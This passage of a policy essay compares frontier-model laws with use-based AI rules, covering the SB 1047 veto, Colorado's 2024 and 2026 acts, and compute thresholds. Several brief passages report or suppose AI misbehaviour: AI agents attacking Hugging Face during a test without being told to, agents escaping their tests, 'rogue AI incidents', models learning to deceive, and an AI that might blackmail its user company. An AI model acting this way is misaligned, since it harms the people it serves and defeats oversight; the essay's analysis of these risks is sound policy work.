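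Small scoring systems probably cause harm much more often than these records show. Newspapers report a robotaxi in a flood, but a patient whom a care programme never calls has no incident to report. Obermeyer and colleagues found the bias only by comparing scores with signs of actual illness.

Incidents inside AI companies are also missing from the count. In October 2026, OpenAI disclosed four more, including two that it rated critical but had not discovered or disclosed until months after they happened (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*). By then, OpenAI and Anthropic were investigating tens of thousands of episodes of unexpected behaviour by their models, according to an Axios report described in *AI: Frontier AI ‘Incidents’ go from a Trickle to a Flood* (Parekh, 2026). *The Watchtower Imperative* (2026) argues that published totals are severe underestimates,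 partly because the laws set such high thresholds for reporting.

The record of past incidents is good evidence that frontier laws leave out most of the harm people report today, but weak evidence about whether those laws are worth having. Frontier laws exist to prevent rare and very large events. If the chance of a mass-casualty attack using AI were 2% a year, there would still be about an 82% chance of going ten years without one.

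### Newsom's objection to SB 1047

California had a version of this argument in 2024 over SB 1047, the frontier bill introduced by State Senator Scott Wiener. The Assembly passed it by 48 votes to 16 and the Senate by 30 to 9, according to the European Audiovisual Observatory. Besides the safety plans and liability described earlier, the bill would have required developers to be able to shut down models under their direct control, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024). It would also have placed duties on companies that supply the computing power for training. Google, Meta and OpenAI opposed the bill, while Anthropic and Elon Musk cautiously supported it, according to Axios' *Newsom vetoes controversial California AI bill* (2024).

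Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September. In his *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024), he agreed that the state couldn't wait for a catastrophe before acting, but objected to choosing models by their cost and the computation used to train them. He wrote that smaller, specialised models might be as dangerous as the ones the bill covered, or more so, and that the bill could therefore give the public "a false sense of security". He also objected that it ignored where people would use a system and whether it would make critical decisions or handle sensitive data. He thought the bill would have applied strict standards to "even the most basic functions" whenever a large system performed them.

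Robodebt supports Newsom's point that a small system can do great harm, but it doesn't show how he would have improved the bill. Dividing an income by 26 takes no training, so no computation threshold would have covered it. A legislature that wants to prevent another Robodebt has to write a rule about benefit decisions. Newsom may have been thinking of small models built for a dangerous purpose, such as designing pathogens. Such models would be a serious problem for any threshold based on size, but his message gives no example.

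Newsom's complaint about basic functions is weaker. In *Newsom Vetoes SB 1047*, Zvi Mowshowitz replied that the bill addressed only whether a model was safe to release in general and did not restrict its functions. A shop that used a large model to answer customers' questions would not have needed its own safety plan. The developer might have passed some of its costs on to the shop, but that is a much milder complaint.

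A year after vetoing SB 1047, Newsom signed SB 53, which also targets a handful of frontier developers. He may have objected more to SB 1047's specific duties than to singling out the largest companies.

### Is safety a property of a model?

Narayanan and Kapoor make a more careful version of Newsom's point about context in their March 2024 essay *AI safety is not a model property*. They argue that whether an output is dangerous usually depends on facts the model doesn't have. For instance, a phishing email may only mention a close deadline and ask the reader to click a link. The harm is in the web page behind the link, which the model can't access. To stop its model from writing such emails, a developer would have to stop it from writing ordinary emails too.

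Narayanan and Kapoor make similar arguments about disinformation and biological weapons. Someone who wants to mislead people can ask a model for an accurate summary of a news story and add the misleading context afterwards. Someone trying to make a pathogen would mostly ask about laboratory work that legitimate biologists also do. They conclude that most defences against misuse belong outside the model, at the points where attackers use its output. For phishing, that means email scanners and lists of malicious websites.

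They do see a use for testing models. They want outside experts to lead the tests, since a developer has little reason to look hard for proof that its own model helps hackers, and they want the results treated as an early warning of what attackers will soon be able to do. They would also require whoever hosts a model to monitor and report misuse. A frontier law could include these proposals quite easily. The argument mainly counts against certifying a model as safe without doing anything more.

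Narayanan and Kapoor's essay also covers less than its title suggests. They say that it is mainly about misuse and that its argument applies less strongly to bias and accidents. They make an exception for sexual images of children, which a model should refuse to produce in any context. They also accept that studying models makes sense when people rely on flawed answers, such as wrong information about elections. If a chatbot gives the wrong registration deadline, the answer is wrong whoever is asking. Cullen O'Keefe (2024), in *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property*, sensibly concludes that some protections belong in the model and others in the product or the place where people use it.

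The health-risk algorithm illustrates their point better than some of their own examples, even though nobody misused it. An insurer could use the same cost predictions to plan its budget without hurting anyone. The predictions became harmful when hospitals used them to decide who was ill. Testing the model alone would not have revealed the harm unless the tester knew how the hospital planned to use the score.

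The attack on Hugging Face is a harder case. Hugging Face itself stopped the intrusion, which is the kind of defence Narayanan and Kapoor favour, but it would be odd to leave all the precautions to whichever company a developer's agents attack.

### The competition for attention

Supporters of frontier laws can reply that they never meant those laws to cover every harm. The four senators' framework addressed only extreme risks, and Jérémie Harris, testifying to Canada's Parliament, wanted rules on applications as well. People don't fault a fair-lending law for not dealing with biological weapons.

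This reply is good as long as other laws cover the harms that frontier laws leave out. Older laws were eventually applied to two of the systems described above. Australia's government conceded in court in 2019 that it could not lawfully base a debt on averaged income alone, and the Dutch data protection authority fined the tax administration €2.75 million in 2021. But in both countries, the remedy came years after officials started sending the demands.

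Critics answer that politicians' time and regulators' money are limited. After the British government held an international summit on AI safety in November 2023, an opinion piece published by AlgoSoc (2023), a Dutch research programme on algorithms and society, said that policy had taken "a wrong turn" because of the "frontier model" agenda. It said the result looked increasingly like "safety washing".

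California's experience doesn't fit well with the worry that frontier rules distract legislators from other AI harms. The legislature that passed SB 1047 also passed many bills on other AI problems, and Governor Newsom wrote that he had signed more than a dozen on "specific, known risks" in the 30 days before he vetoed SB 1047. The worry that frontier rules take money and staff from other enforcement is more plausible, because few people can audit an AI system, and an agency that assigns them to frontier developers has fewer left to check the systems that welfare offices use. But there is little direct evidence that this has happened.

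There is better evidence that the focus on frontier AI affects which harms get counted. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, which applies from 2027, require incident reports from only a few developers, and only about catastrophic harm, security breaches and loss of control. Mengesha and colleagues point out that neither law requires anyone to publish the reports. *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026), a newer catalogue of 487 records, deliberately leaves out non-generative systems that rank people or decide eligibility. That scope is reasonable for a registry of agents, but it excludes systems like the health-risk algorithm.

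If most new records follow this pattern, governments will learn a lot about agents that escape their tests but very little about people who wrongly lose a benefit. The EU's AI Act also requires reports of serious incidents from high-risk systems, but it doesn't require the authorities to combine or publish them. Publishing even basic totals would help show whether frontier models get disproportionate attention.

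## Are rules on uses enough by themselves?

Frontier laws miss most of the harm that people report today, so a legislature might ask whether it needs them or could regulate only how people use AI. Many investors, companies and researchers recommend regulating only uses, and Colorado has tried something close to it. The state passed a law on high-risk uses in 2024 and a replacement in 2026, but by early December 2026 it had not enforced either.

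### The case for regulating uses alone

The law already treats most tools this way. Attacking someone with a hammer is a crime, but no special statute governs how hammers are made. Perault (2025) makes this comparison in *Regulate AI Use, Not AI Development* and adds one from computing. American law put no burdens on the protocols that carry web pages and email, but people who use them to break the law are still liable. Perault works for a16z, a venture capital firm that invests in AI companies and would gain from lighter rules on developers. His point about consumers doesn't depend on that, though. Fraud and discrimination are illegal whatever tool someone uses, and a rule about training models doesn't make a fraudster any more liable.

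The hammer comparison works better for a phishing email than for the attack on Hugging Face, where nobody had told the agents to attack anyone.

Another argument is that existing regulators know their fields. In response to the May 2023 Senate hearing, Hodan Omaar of the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, said that one agency for all AI made as little sense as one for "all human decision-making". Harm in consumer finance is very different from harm in healthcare, so the United States has separate regulators for them. Omaar wanted Congress to give those regulators more technical experts. Perault also concedes that prosecutors may need training and that agencies may need to share information.

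A developer also can't control everything that people do with a general tool. Jeremy Howard, an AI researcher whom Willison (2024) quotes, compares a model to a web browser, a calculator or a word processor. He thinks that if developers were liable for every misuse, only big companies with large legal teams could afford to build such tools. He would instead regulate high-risk applications in areas such as healthcare and criminal justice.

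People who say "regulate uses" can mean two things. Perault mostly wants governments to enforce existing laws against harmful conduct, while others want new duties for anyone who uses AI for a particular purpose. Dean Ball, Ramakrishnan's co-author, separates the two in Hyperdimensional's *What GPT-4o illustrates about AI Regulation*. His example is the EU's ban on using AI to infer people's emotions at work or in education, which has exceptions for medical and safety reasons. Ball would regulate conduct, whatever technology is involved. A manager may lawfully guess an employee's mood from her face, so Ball sees no obvious reason to forbid ChatGPT from doing the same.

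Laws on conduct have a practical weakness here, because rejected applicants may not know that a model ranked them. That is the best reason for adding duties specific to AI, such as a duty to tell people when an AI system helped make a decision about them.

### Models that nobody can recall

Use-based rules have a clear advantage once a developer has published a model's weights, because the developer can no longer withdraw the model or monitor its use. A rule on hiring applies to recruiters whether they download a free model or pay to use Claude.

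*Why the DEFIANCE Act and FTC Ban on Fake Product Reviews* cites the Federal Trade Commission, the American consumer protection agency, which banned fake reviews without targeting the companies whose models can write them. As with phishing emails, a model may be unable to distinguish a spammer's request from an honest customer's.

Open-weight models are now close behind the best closed ones. Sebastian Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) used benchmark scores to calculate the gap on 3 December 2026. The best open-weight model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best publicly available closed models, and the best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was about six months behind. The gap may be larger for hacking, which matters more to frontier laws. In October, the research group Epoch AI put the hacking gap at six to seven months in *Open-weight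 AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (2026).

If a law keeps a dangerous ability out of closed models, people may still be able to download an open model with the same ability about half a year later. This weakens frontier rules considerably, especially when the open model comes from another country.

Rules on uses work on recruiters and banks, which want to stay within the law, but they do little about someone who downloads a model to break into a hospital's computers, which is already a crime. Tech Policy Press' *How to Regulate Unsecured Open-Source AI* similarly argues that scammers and hostile states ignore licence terms. The best time to keep a dangerous model away from such people is before its developer publishes the weights, when rules on uses don't yet apply. A six-month delay is also worthwhile if defenders use it to fix flaws that the next open model could exploit.

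### A job advertisement in Texas

Rules on uses can also cover far more than rules on models. Ball and Ramakrishnan's example comes from HB 1709, the Texas bill on consequential decisions, whose basic framework legislators have proposed in at least a dozen states. The reasoning goes as follows:

1. An employer advertises a job on social media.
2. The platform's algorithm chooses which users see the advertisement.
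3. People who don't see it are less likely to apply. The algorithm has therefore arguably had a material effect on their access to a job, and the bill counted anything with such an effect as a decision.
4. Employment decisions were high-risk under the bill, so the employer might have had to write an impact assessment and a risk management plan for its use of social media.

Ball and Ramakrishnan think the same could have happened to an employer that used a language model to help draft the job description. The employer in their example is a small business, which doesn't quite fit, since they also say the bill exempted companies the federal government classes as small. A company just above the size limit would still have had the problem. They expect some businesses would have given up on AI rather than answer technical questions that even experts find difficult. In others, they think senior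 managers would have taken control of how staff use AI, leaving less room for the experiments through which new technology usually spreads.

A judge might have rejected such a broad reading, and a legislature can prevent it with a single line. Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) excludes "advertising, marketing, differentiated product recommendations, search, or content moderation" from consequential decisions. It also leaves out tools used solely to draft or summarise information for human review. The job advertisement is therefore more an argument for careful drafting than against use-based rules. But the exclusion also means that Colorado's act doesn't cover a platform that shows an engineering job almost entirely to men.

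### Colorado's first law

Governor Jared Polis signed Colorado's original law, SB 24-205, on 17 May 2024. It was the first broad US state law on high-risk AI. It covered systems that played a substantial role in decisions about education, employment, finance, government services, healthcare, housing, insurance or legal services.

Developers and deployers had to take reasonable care to avoid algorithmic discrimination, and to report any they discovered to the state's attorney general within 90 days. Developers also had to document their systems. Deployers had to manage risks, assess each system's impact regularly, tell people about it, and offer reasons and an appeal after an adverse decision. Deployers with fewer than 50 full-time staff were exempt from some of these duties if they met certain conditions.

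Polis signed the law with misgivings about its effect on the technology industry. He expected legislators to revise it before it took effect on 1 February 2026, but they couldn't agree how. A bill to narrow and postpone the law failed in May 2025. Representative Brianna Titone, one of that bill's sponsors, then filibustered an attempt to postpone the law through a different bill. In August Polis called a special session, where consumer and labour groups supported one proposal and business groups another. The legislators agreed on little except a new start date, 30 June 2026.

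In April 2026, Elon Musk's company xAI sued, arguing that the law violated the First Amendment's protection of free speech. On 27 April, a federal court issued a temporary restraining order blocking enforcement during the litigation (Scace, 2026, *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law*). The legislature passed SB 26-189 on 12 May, and Polis signed it two days later (Digital Policy Alert, *Colorado General Assembly adopted bill concerning the use of automated decision-making technology*).

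### What the replacement dropped and kept

The new act has no duty of reasonable care and doesn't require risk management programmes or impact assessments, as the law firm Davis Polk notes in Davis Polk's *Colorado repeals and replaces landmark AI Act*. Legal services are no longer on the list of covered areas. The remaining duties are mostly about giving people information. Suppose an employer uses a tool to rank job applicants and rejects one whom it ranked low:

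1. The tool's developer must already have told the employer what the tool is for, what kinds of data went into training it and what its known limitations are.
2. The employer must give notice before using the tool. A prominent public notice is enough.
3. Within 30 days of rejecting the applicant, the employer must describe the decision and the tool's role in plain language.
4. The applicant can then have false information about her corrected, though not the score itself. She can also ask for a person to reconsider the decision, which the employer must allow "to the extent commercially reasonable".

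Under these duties, rejected applicants would learn that a tool had ranked them, but the duties would do much less to reveal bias. Nobody has to check whether the tool ranks women below equally qualified men, and an explanation to one applicant can't show a pattern across thousands. Obermeyer and colleagues found the bias in the health-risk algorithm only by comparing many patients. Impact assessments would have been the part of the old law most likely to catch similar bias. Colorado's discrimination laws still apply, but an applicant who sues under them has to find the evidence.

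Apart from a few provisions, mostly on rulemaking, SB 26-189 takes effect on 1 January 2027, including its repeal of the 2024 law. The 2024 law was therefore still on the books when it reached its start date in June 2026, but the court order prevented its enforcement. Mills (2026), in *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit*, reported on 8 October that enforcement was still suspended and xAI's suit was continuing. That suit challenges the 2024 law, and an order against that law wouldn't automatically cover the replacement. Davis Polk describes the new start date as conditional on the attorney general finishing the rules in time, but the act's effective-date clause contains no such condition.

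### The dispute over the rules

The act requires the attorney general, Phil Weiser, to adopt rules by 1 January. His office published a draft in August, revised it on 6 October and held a hearing on 26 October. Much of the dispute is about when a tool "materially influences" a decision. Under the act, the tool's output must be more than a trivial factor and must affect the outcome.

The October draft presumes that this has happened if the output was about the person, the decision-maker reviewed it, and the decision agreed with it. An employer can rebut the presumption, for example by showing that someone independently reviewed substantial information about the applicant. Crenshaw (2026) objects to the presumption in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, written on behalf of the US Chamber of Commerce, a business federation. He argues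 that it confuses correlation with causation, because a manager who would have rejected the applicant anyway looks the same as one who followed the tool.

He is right that the two can look the same from outside, but only the employer has the records. If the applicant had to prove that the tool made the difference, an employer could avoid the act by asking someone to glance at each ranking. It seems reasonable to presume that the tool made the difference and let the employer rebut that.

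The Chamber's objection to the rule on human review is weaker. Crenshaw says that the act requires only a trained reviewer with authority to override the decision, but the reviewer must also consider relevant primary evidence, avoid defaulting to the tool's output, and have enough information to understand it.

Crenshaw also asks Weiser to exclude tools that apply fixed criteria set by people, such as an eligibility cut-off, because they have no discretion. Robodebt also applied a fixed formula without discretion, and the formula was wrong.

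The Chamber has a better case on timing, since companies will see the final rules only shortly before they must comply. Weiser's office says it will focus on "egregious and intentional violations" while companies adjust, but Crenshaw points out that this statement doesn't bind the office. He wants at least 12 months between publication and the first duties, or staged deadlines that start with human review. Technology and banking groups also complained about the short deadline and conflicts with existing laws, according to Law360's *Colo. AI Rules Face Calls For Longer Compliance Window*.

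EPIC, a privacy research group, thinks the rules are too weak. It called them a positive step, but its lawyer told the October hearing that many would let deployers "continue to avoid responsibility". In July, EPIC (2026) and two other consumer groups had asked Weiser to use the rules to close loopholes in the act. He can do this only where the act's wording allows it, because a rule can't override a statute.

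### The same hiring tool in two states

California's rules on automated decisions, adopted under its consumer privacy act, also begin on 1 January 2027. *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026) compares them with Colorado's act. The main differences are as follows.

| | Colorado | California |
|---|---|---|
| Organisations covered | Those of any size, including nonprofits | Businesses with revenue above about $28 million, data on at least 100,000 consumers or households a year, or more than half their revenue from selling or sharing personal data |
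| When a tool counts | Its output is more than a trivial factor and affects the decision | The business uses its output to decide without human involvement |
| Areas covered | Education, employment, housing, finance, healthcare, insurance, and essential government services and benefits | Education, employment, housing, finance and healthcare |
| Before the decision | A short notice, which can be a public posting | A detailed notice about how the tool works and people's rights |
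| Human alternative | A review after an adverse decision, where commercially reasonable | A chance to opt out or a human appeal, with exceptions |

Suppose a company with revenue of $50 million hires in both states. A tool scores the applicants, and a manager who understands the scores reads every application and makes the final choice. California's rules don't apply, because they don't cover a tool used with this much human involvement. Colorado's act applies if the scores affect her choices. If a company with revenue of $5 million lets the tool decide alone, Colorado's act applies, but California's rules apply only if the company handles or sells a lot of personal data.

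This is what businesses usually mean by fragmentation. CCIA (2026), a trade association for technology companies, warned Colorado about fragmentation and asked for a threshold closer to California's. Laws within a single state can also conflict. FPF, a privacy think tank, asked Weiser to ease tensions between the new act and Colorado's privacy act.

### Uses that no rule covers

Colorado's act defers to sector law in several areas, as Omaar's argument would suggest. Insurers already subject to the state's law on algorithms count as complying with the act in their insurance business. Lenders can use a federal credit notice if it also contains what the act requires. The act doesn't apply to medical devices overseen by the US Food and Drug Administration. The law firm Holland & Knight (2026) notes that the 2024 law lacked such provisions or had less developed versions.

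But deferring to another law can leave a gap if that law is about something else. The act exempts organisations covered by HIPAA, the federal health privacy law, from most of its duties, except in employment decisions. Tech Policy Press' *The US Must Prioritize Use Case AI Regulation* praises HIPAA for already governing how AI tools handle patient data. But a hospital could protect that data perfectly and still use a score that underestimates how ill Black patients are. Under the act, it could use the score to choose whom to help as long as it gave patients a general notice that it uses advanced technologies. The patients could still sue under discrimination law if they found out.

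General chatbots are another difficult case. The act excludes a chatbot that nobody markets, configures or intends for consequential decisions, provided its terms of use forbid using it for them. If a recruiter pastes applications into an ordinary chatbot and asks for the best five, the act may apply because the recruiter intended that use, but the wording is ambiguous.

Colorado dealt with other chatbot harms in a separate law, HB 26-1263. According to the Colorado Attorney General's *Colorado Automated Decision-Making Technology & Chatbot Safety Rulemaking*, companies that operate chatbots will have to estimate users' ages, disclose that users are talking to AI, and have procedures for conversations about suicide and self-harm. The law covers some of the everyday harms that frontier laws don't. But the legislature needed a second statute in the same year for another use of what may be the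 same model, which resembles Jérémie Harris's game of whac-a-mole. Neither of Colorado's 2026 acts was written for agents that attack another company during a test.

Some dangers also arise before anybody uses the model. Ball and Ramakrishnan point out that during training a model could develop a tendency to deceive people, which its users would rarely be able to detect. If an AI system might blackmail the company that uses it, a rule about how the company uses it gives little protection. Rules on uses also require legislators to predict the important uses in advance. An opinion piece in Fortune (2026) objects that certification can't anticipate tools that don't exist yet, but the same objection applies to a statutory list of uses.

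### Thousands of deployers

Ball and Ramakrishnan estimate that five to ten American companies build frontier AI systems. Colorado's act could apply to almost any employer, lender, landlord or school in the state that uses a scoring tool. Those covered must give notice, explain adverse decisions and keep records for three years.

The October draft would add to this work. Crenshaw says that deployers would have to name each source of personal data, including data brokers, and that the draft presumes they know where their vendors got it. If others hold the relevant data, the deployer would have 15 days to send the person concerned a list of them. A large bank can probably manage this, but a landlord with six flats who pays for a tenant-screening service would depend on that service for nearly all of it.

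The state is also short of people to check compliance. For the 2026–27 fiscal year, the act gives the Department of Law $46,190, on the assumption that it will need 0.4 of an additional employee, or about two days of work a week. The act will be in force for only half of that year, and the department has other staff, but this is very little for so many deployers. Weiser's office will probably have to rely on complaints. The act also gives people no new right to sue. Until 2030, a company generally has 60 days to correct a violation that the attorney general thinks it can cure, unless the violation was knowing or repeated.

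Developers can do some of the work more efficiently than their customers can. One company can describe its tool's purpose and limitations once and send the same document to a thousand customers, which is why Colorado kept that duty. Even a law about uses may therefore need rules for developers, though Colorado's duty depends on the tool's purpose rather than its training compute.

### What common definitions would fix

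A common definition would remove much of the conflict between states. If Colorado and California used the same test for whether a tool is covered, a company that hires in both could assess its tool once. Some differences are even easier to remove. AFSA's *Colorado Automated Decision-Making Technology Act (SB 26-189) Rules* (2026), written on behalf of the consumer credit industry, noted that Colorado's August draft already used California's deadlines for answering consumers' requests.

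The harder differences are disagreements about policy. California's rules treat a competent human decision-maker as enough protection, while Colorado's act doesn't. Lawmakers writing a common definition would have to choose between these views. Adopting California's would leave many people in Colorado without an explanation, and adopting Colorado's would impose new duties on many more Californian businesses. Differences between sectors may be worth keeping, since a patient and a loan applicant need different information.

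Definitions and guidance can't do much about uses that no rule covers, because guidance can't create a duty that the legislature left out. The legislature would have to extend an existing regulator's powers to these uses or make some authority responsible for them. It would also need rules on developers for the most dangerous abilities of general models, because no hospital, bank or employer can prevent the harm.

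Guidance could make compliance cheaper for deployers, particularly small ones. The landlord would benefit from a standard notice and a screening service that supplies its documentation in a standard form. But detailed guidance can also create work. The law firm Seyfarth warned that Colorado's draft rules may require much more of companies than the statutes alone suggest. The landlord would still have to explain each refusal, since the screening service may not know why he turned someone down.

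## How should a law decide who counts as a frontier developer?

A law regulating developers of the most dangerous general models has to define which developers it covers, because the word "frontier" is too vague on its own. LawAI's *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* explains that a vague definition would lead some companies to follow rules that didn't apply to them and others to break rules without knowing it.

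A good trigger covers the developers whose models could do great harm and no one else. It also lets developers work out in advance whether the law will apply to them, because some duties, such as protecting the weights from theft, have to start before training ends. California's SB 53 has similar aims. Its text, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), requires the state's technology department to review the law's definitions every year. The department must consider how early and how easily a developer can tell whether the law covers it, and whether anyone else can check. The first recommendations are due by 1 January 2027, according to the California Department of Technology's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act*.

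No trigger is perfect. Risk rises gradually, but a threshold can cover one model and exclude another that is nearly identical. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* treats thresholds as compromises between what should attract scrutiny and what a regulator can measure.

### Estimating training compute

Most frontier laws use training compute, the number of arithmetic operations that went into training a model. The usual estimate is:

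training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the numbers that training adjusts, and tokens are the words or parts of words in the training text. To process one token, a model performs about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. Working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more per parameter. Training a model with 70 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens therefore takes about 6 × (70 × 10⁹) × (15 × 10¹²) = 6.3 × 10²⁴ operations.

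| Model | Estimated training compute | EU threshold (10²⁵) | California threshold (10²⁶) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70 billion parameters, 15 trillion tokens | 6.3 × 10²⁴ | Below | Below |
| 400 billion parameters, 15 trillion tokens | 3.6 × 10²⁵ | Above | Below |
| 1 trillion parameters, 20 trillion tokens | 1.2 × 10²⁶ | Above | Above |

The formula counts only the parameters the model uses for each token. Many developers now use a "mixture of experts" design, which sends each token through a small part of the network (Rosenthal-Larrea and Finn, 2026, *Beyond FLOPs*). If the trillion-parameter model in the table used only 50 billion parameters per token, training it would take about 6 × 10²⁴ operations, and it would fall below both thresholds.

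The main advantage of a training compute threshold is that developers can predict whether they will cross it, because they choose the model's size and the amount of data before training starts. But others have to trust the developers' figures. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) compared three jurisdictions and found that all of them relied on what developers reported, with no independent way to check.

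### How 10²⁶ became the American threshold

In October 2023, President Biden's Executive Order 14110 set a threshold of 10²⁶ operations as a placeholder until the Department of Commerce could write a more detailed definition. No model on the market exceeded it at the time. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but state laws in California, New York and Illinois use the same threshold, as does the Great American AI Act, a bipartisan draft in Congress, according to Maldonado's *AI’s Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too*.

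Maldonado sees no strong technical basis for the 10²⁶ threshold. Ball and Ramakrishnan found no research suggesting that models become especially dangerous at that level. Supporters of SB 1047 mostly defended the threshold as a rough way to pick out the generation of models after GPT-4.

SB 53 defines two tiers of developer. A "frontier developer" is anyone who has trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ operations. A "large frontier developer", which has more duties, is one that also had revenue above $500 million in the previous year, counting its affiliates. Because the developer must itself have used, or intend to use, that much computing power, a start-up that downloads a huge open-weight model and adjusts it slightly doesn't appear to qualify.

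In the EU, a model trained with more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations is only presumed to pose systemic risk. Its developer can argue that it is less capable than the most advanced models, and the European Commission can designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk. The state definitions include neither option.

### Where training compute misleads

In September 2024, the month Newsom vetoed SB 1047, OpenAI released o1, a model trained to reason at length before answering, and o1-mini, a much smaller version that beat many frontier models at coding and mathematics. Ball and Ramakrishnan think SB 1047 would almost certainly not have covered o1-mini. They cite a Microsoft paper that put it at about 100 billion parameters, though they warn that this figure could be wrong. Training a model of that size on 15 trillion tokens would take 9 × 10²⁴ operations, which is below even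 the EU's threshold.

That figure leaves out the compute used for reinforcement learning, in which a developer rewards a model for good answers after its initial training on text. SB 53 counts that compute. Ball and Ramakrishnan reported in 2025 that this later training used perhaps 10% to 20% of a model's total compute. At 20%, the hypothetical 100-billion-parameter model would reach about 1.1 × 10²⁵ operations, just over the EU's threshold but still far below California's. Counting every operation also doesn't help much if reinforcement learning improves a model more per operation than earlier training did.

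Models like o1 also get better at many tasks when they have more time to think, so their abilities depend partly on the compute used to run them. Two years after o1, *Beyond Training* (September 2026) found that every existing regime still based its obligations on training compute and none on compute at the time of use. A legislature can't simply add the two together, because a weak but popular chatbot might then cross the threshold by answering a lot of questions. *Beyond Training* concludes that training thresholds are still useful for identifying models that may be highly capable, but can't govern what happens after training.

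Small models can also gain abilities from large ones through distillation, in which a developer trains a model on the outputs of a more capable one. This takes far less computation than building the same abilities from scratch. New York's RAISE Act originally covered some distilled models, but Maldonado notes that amendments in March 2026 removed them in favour of California's wording. Under California's SB 53, a company that distils its own frontier model is still a frontier developer, but many of its duties apply only to models above the threshold. For example, the act encourages reports of critical safety incidents involving smaller foundation models but doesn't require them. If a different company does the distilling, the act may not cover it at all.

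Text written by other models, known as synthetic data, complicates the count further. Suppose a trillion-parameter model wrote 5 trillion of the 15 trillion tokens used to train the 70-billion-parameter model in the table. Generating that text takes about two operations per parameter per token, or 10²⁵ in total. Adding the 6.3 × 10²⁴ operations used in training gives 1.6 × 10²⁵, above the EU's threshold. The recitals of the EU's act include synthetic data generation in the total, but SB 53's definition doesn't mention it. Ball and Ramakrishnan list similar questions, such as whether to count a training run that failed and had to restart.

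Training compute also doesn't measure how many copies of a model are working together. The attack on Hugging Face involved hundreds of copies, and the extra copies needed no extra training.

Lastly, developers keep finding ways to get the same performance from less computation. Reason Foundation's *California’s AI law works by staying narrow* says that efficiency has often doubled every 16 months. At that rate, a developer in December 2026 could match a model trained with 10²⁶ operations in October 2023 using about 2 × 10²⁵. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) estimates an improvement of around 400% a year, which would lower the figure to roughly 10²⁴. On either estimate, a fixed threshold misses increasingly capable models over time.

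Meanwhile, training runs are growing, so a fixed threshold also covers more models that are no longer at the frontier. Grok 3 was the first model to pass 10²⁶, in February 2025, and Maldonado cites projections of about 30 notable models above it by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. The EU's lower line is already crowded. At least 30 models had crossed it by June 2025, according to Sexton (2026), in *What Are Frontier AI Models?*

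### Keeping the definition up to date

An agency could raise or lower the threshold regularly, but many laws make this hard. California's technology department can only recommend changes, which take effect only if the legislature passes them. The European Commission can change its threshold itself, but as of April 2026 it had not committed to doing so, despite requests from experts and EU governments (Bertuzzi, 2026, *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*).

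A US federal agency usually needs several months to several years to change a rule. Since the Supreme Court's 2024 decision in *Loper Bright*, courts no longer have to accept an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute. If Congress wants an agency to redefine "frontier model" as the technology changes, it should say so explicitly, because permission to change only the numerical threshold might not be enough.

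American export controls on supercomputers had this problem. In the 1990s, officials defined a supercomputer by how many millions of theoretical operations it could perform per second. *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”* describes how ordinary computers soon reached the limit and the Clinton administration had to raise it repeatedly. Eventually the measure stopped being useful, and for several years the controls were ineffective at best.

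A legislature could instead tie the threshold to the largest training run so far, for example by covering any model trained with at least a tenth as much compute. The threshold would then move with the frontier without a new law. But a developer couldn't be sure whether the law covered it without knowing how much compute its rivals had used, and the threshold would still miss small models with dangerous abilities.

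### Regulating the company instead

Ball and Ramakrishnan think many of these problems come from using the model to decide when the law applies. Ball had already argued that developers adjust their models almost every week, and that future models may keep learning after release, so it may become hard to say where one model ends and the next begins. Companies change more slowly, and a legislator without technical training can follow what they spend. Ball and Ramakrishnan's sample wording has two parts:

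1. It defines the relevant research as work to develop or train advanced models on large and varied data, with the aim of making them perform a wide range of intellectual tasks about as well as people or better.
2. It covers any person or company that spent more than $1 billion on this research in the previous calendar year, or plans to spend that much in the current one.

The sum is only an illustration, and a legislature could choose another or count only spending on computation.

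The proposal relies on Ball and Ramakrishnan's view that a frontier developer is more like a bank than a drug company. A regulator can assess a drug once, before it goes on sale, but a frontier developer keeps changing a system that hundreds of millions of people may use, while attackers keep looking for new ways to misuse it. The comparison with banks fits open-weight models less well, because a developer can't change copies that people have already downloaded, just as a drug company can't change pills it has already sold.

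Some risks have little to do with any particular model. A developer might fail to protect a secret training method, which a hostile government could then use to build powerful models. The developer might hire someone who sabotages its safety systems, or quietly abolish the committee meant to prevent such sabotage. Two models can also be dangerous together when neither is very dangerous alone. Ball and Ramakrishnan give the example of a highly capable agent that knows no dangerous biology and a weaker model that does.

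Regulating the company also makes reporting simpler. A rule that requires a safety report for each new model has to define "new", which is hard because developers often build models by adjusting or combining old ones. Ball and Ramakrishnan instead propose that each covered company report at regular intervals on any dangerous abilities it has found in its models, and report major decisions in between.

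The attack on Hugging Face supports this part of their argument, because a rule about OpenAI's testing practices could have applied no matter how much computation any one model needed.

### Who would escape a spending trigger?

Suppose a start-up spends $200 million in a year and trains a model with 3 × 10²⁵ operations, using efficient methods and outputs from a larger model. Its model is as good at finding software flaws as the best models were six months earlier. The start-up would fall below both Ball and Ramakrishnan's spending threshold and California's compute threshold.

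Ball and Ramakrishnan accept that dangerous abilities may spread to companies like this one, and admit that they have no very good answer. They argue that the leading companies would still need special rules, since new dangers would probably appear there first, and they want society to invest heavily in protecting critical infrastructure. The California legislature similarly conceded in the findings of SB 53 that smaller companies' models may pose catastrophic risks in the future, and that this may require more legislation.

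A lower spending threshold, such as the one in a Michigan bill, HB 4668, would cover the imaginary start-up, but also many companies whose models pose no unusual danger. According to Reason Foundation, the bill would apply to any company that had spent at least $100 million in the past year and at least $5 million on a single model.

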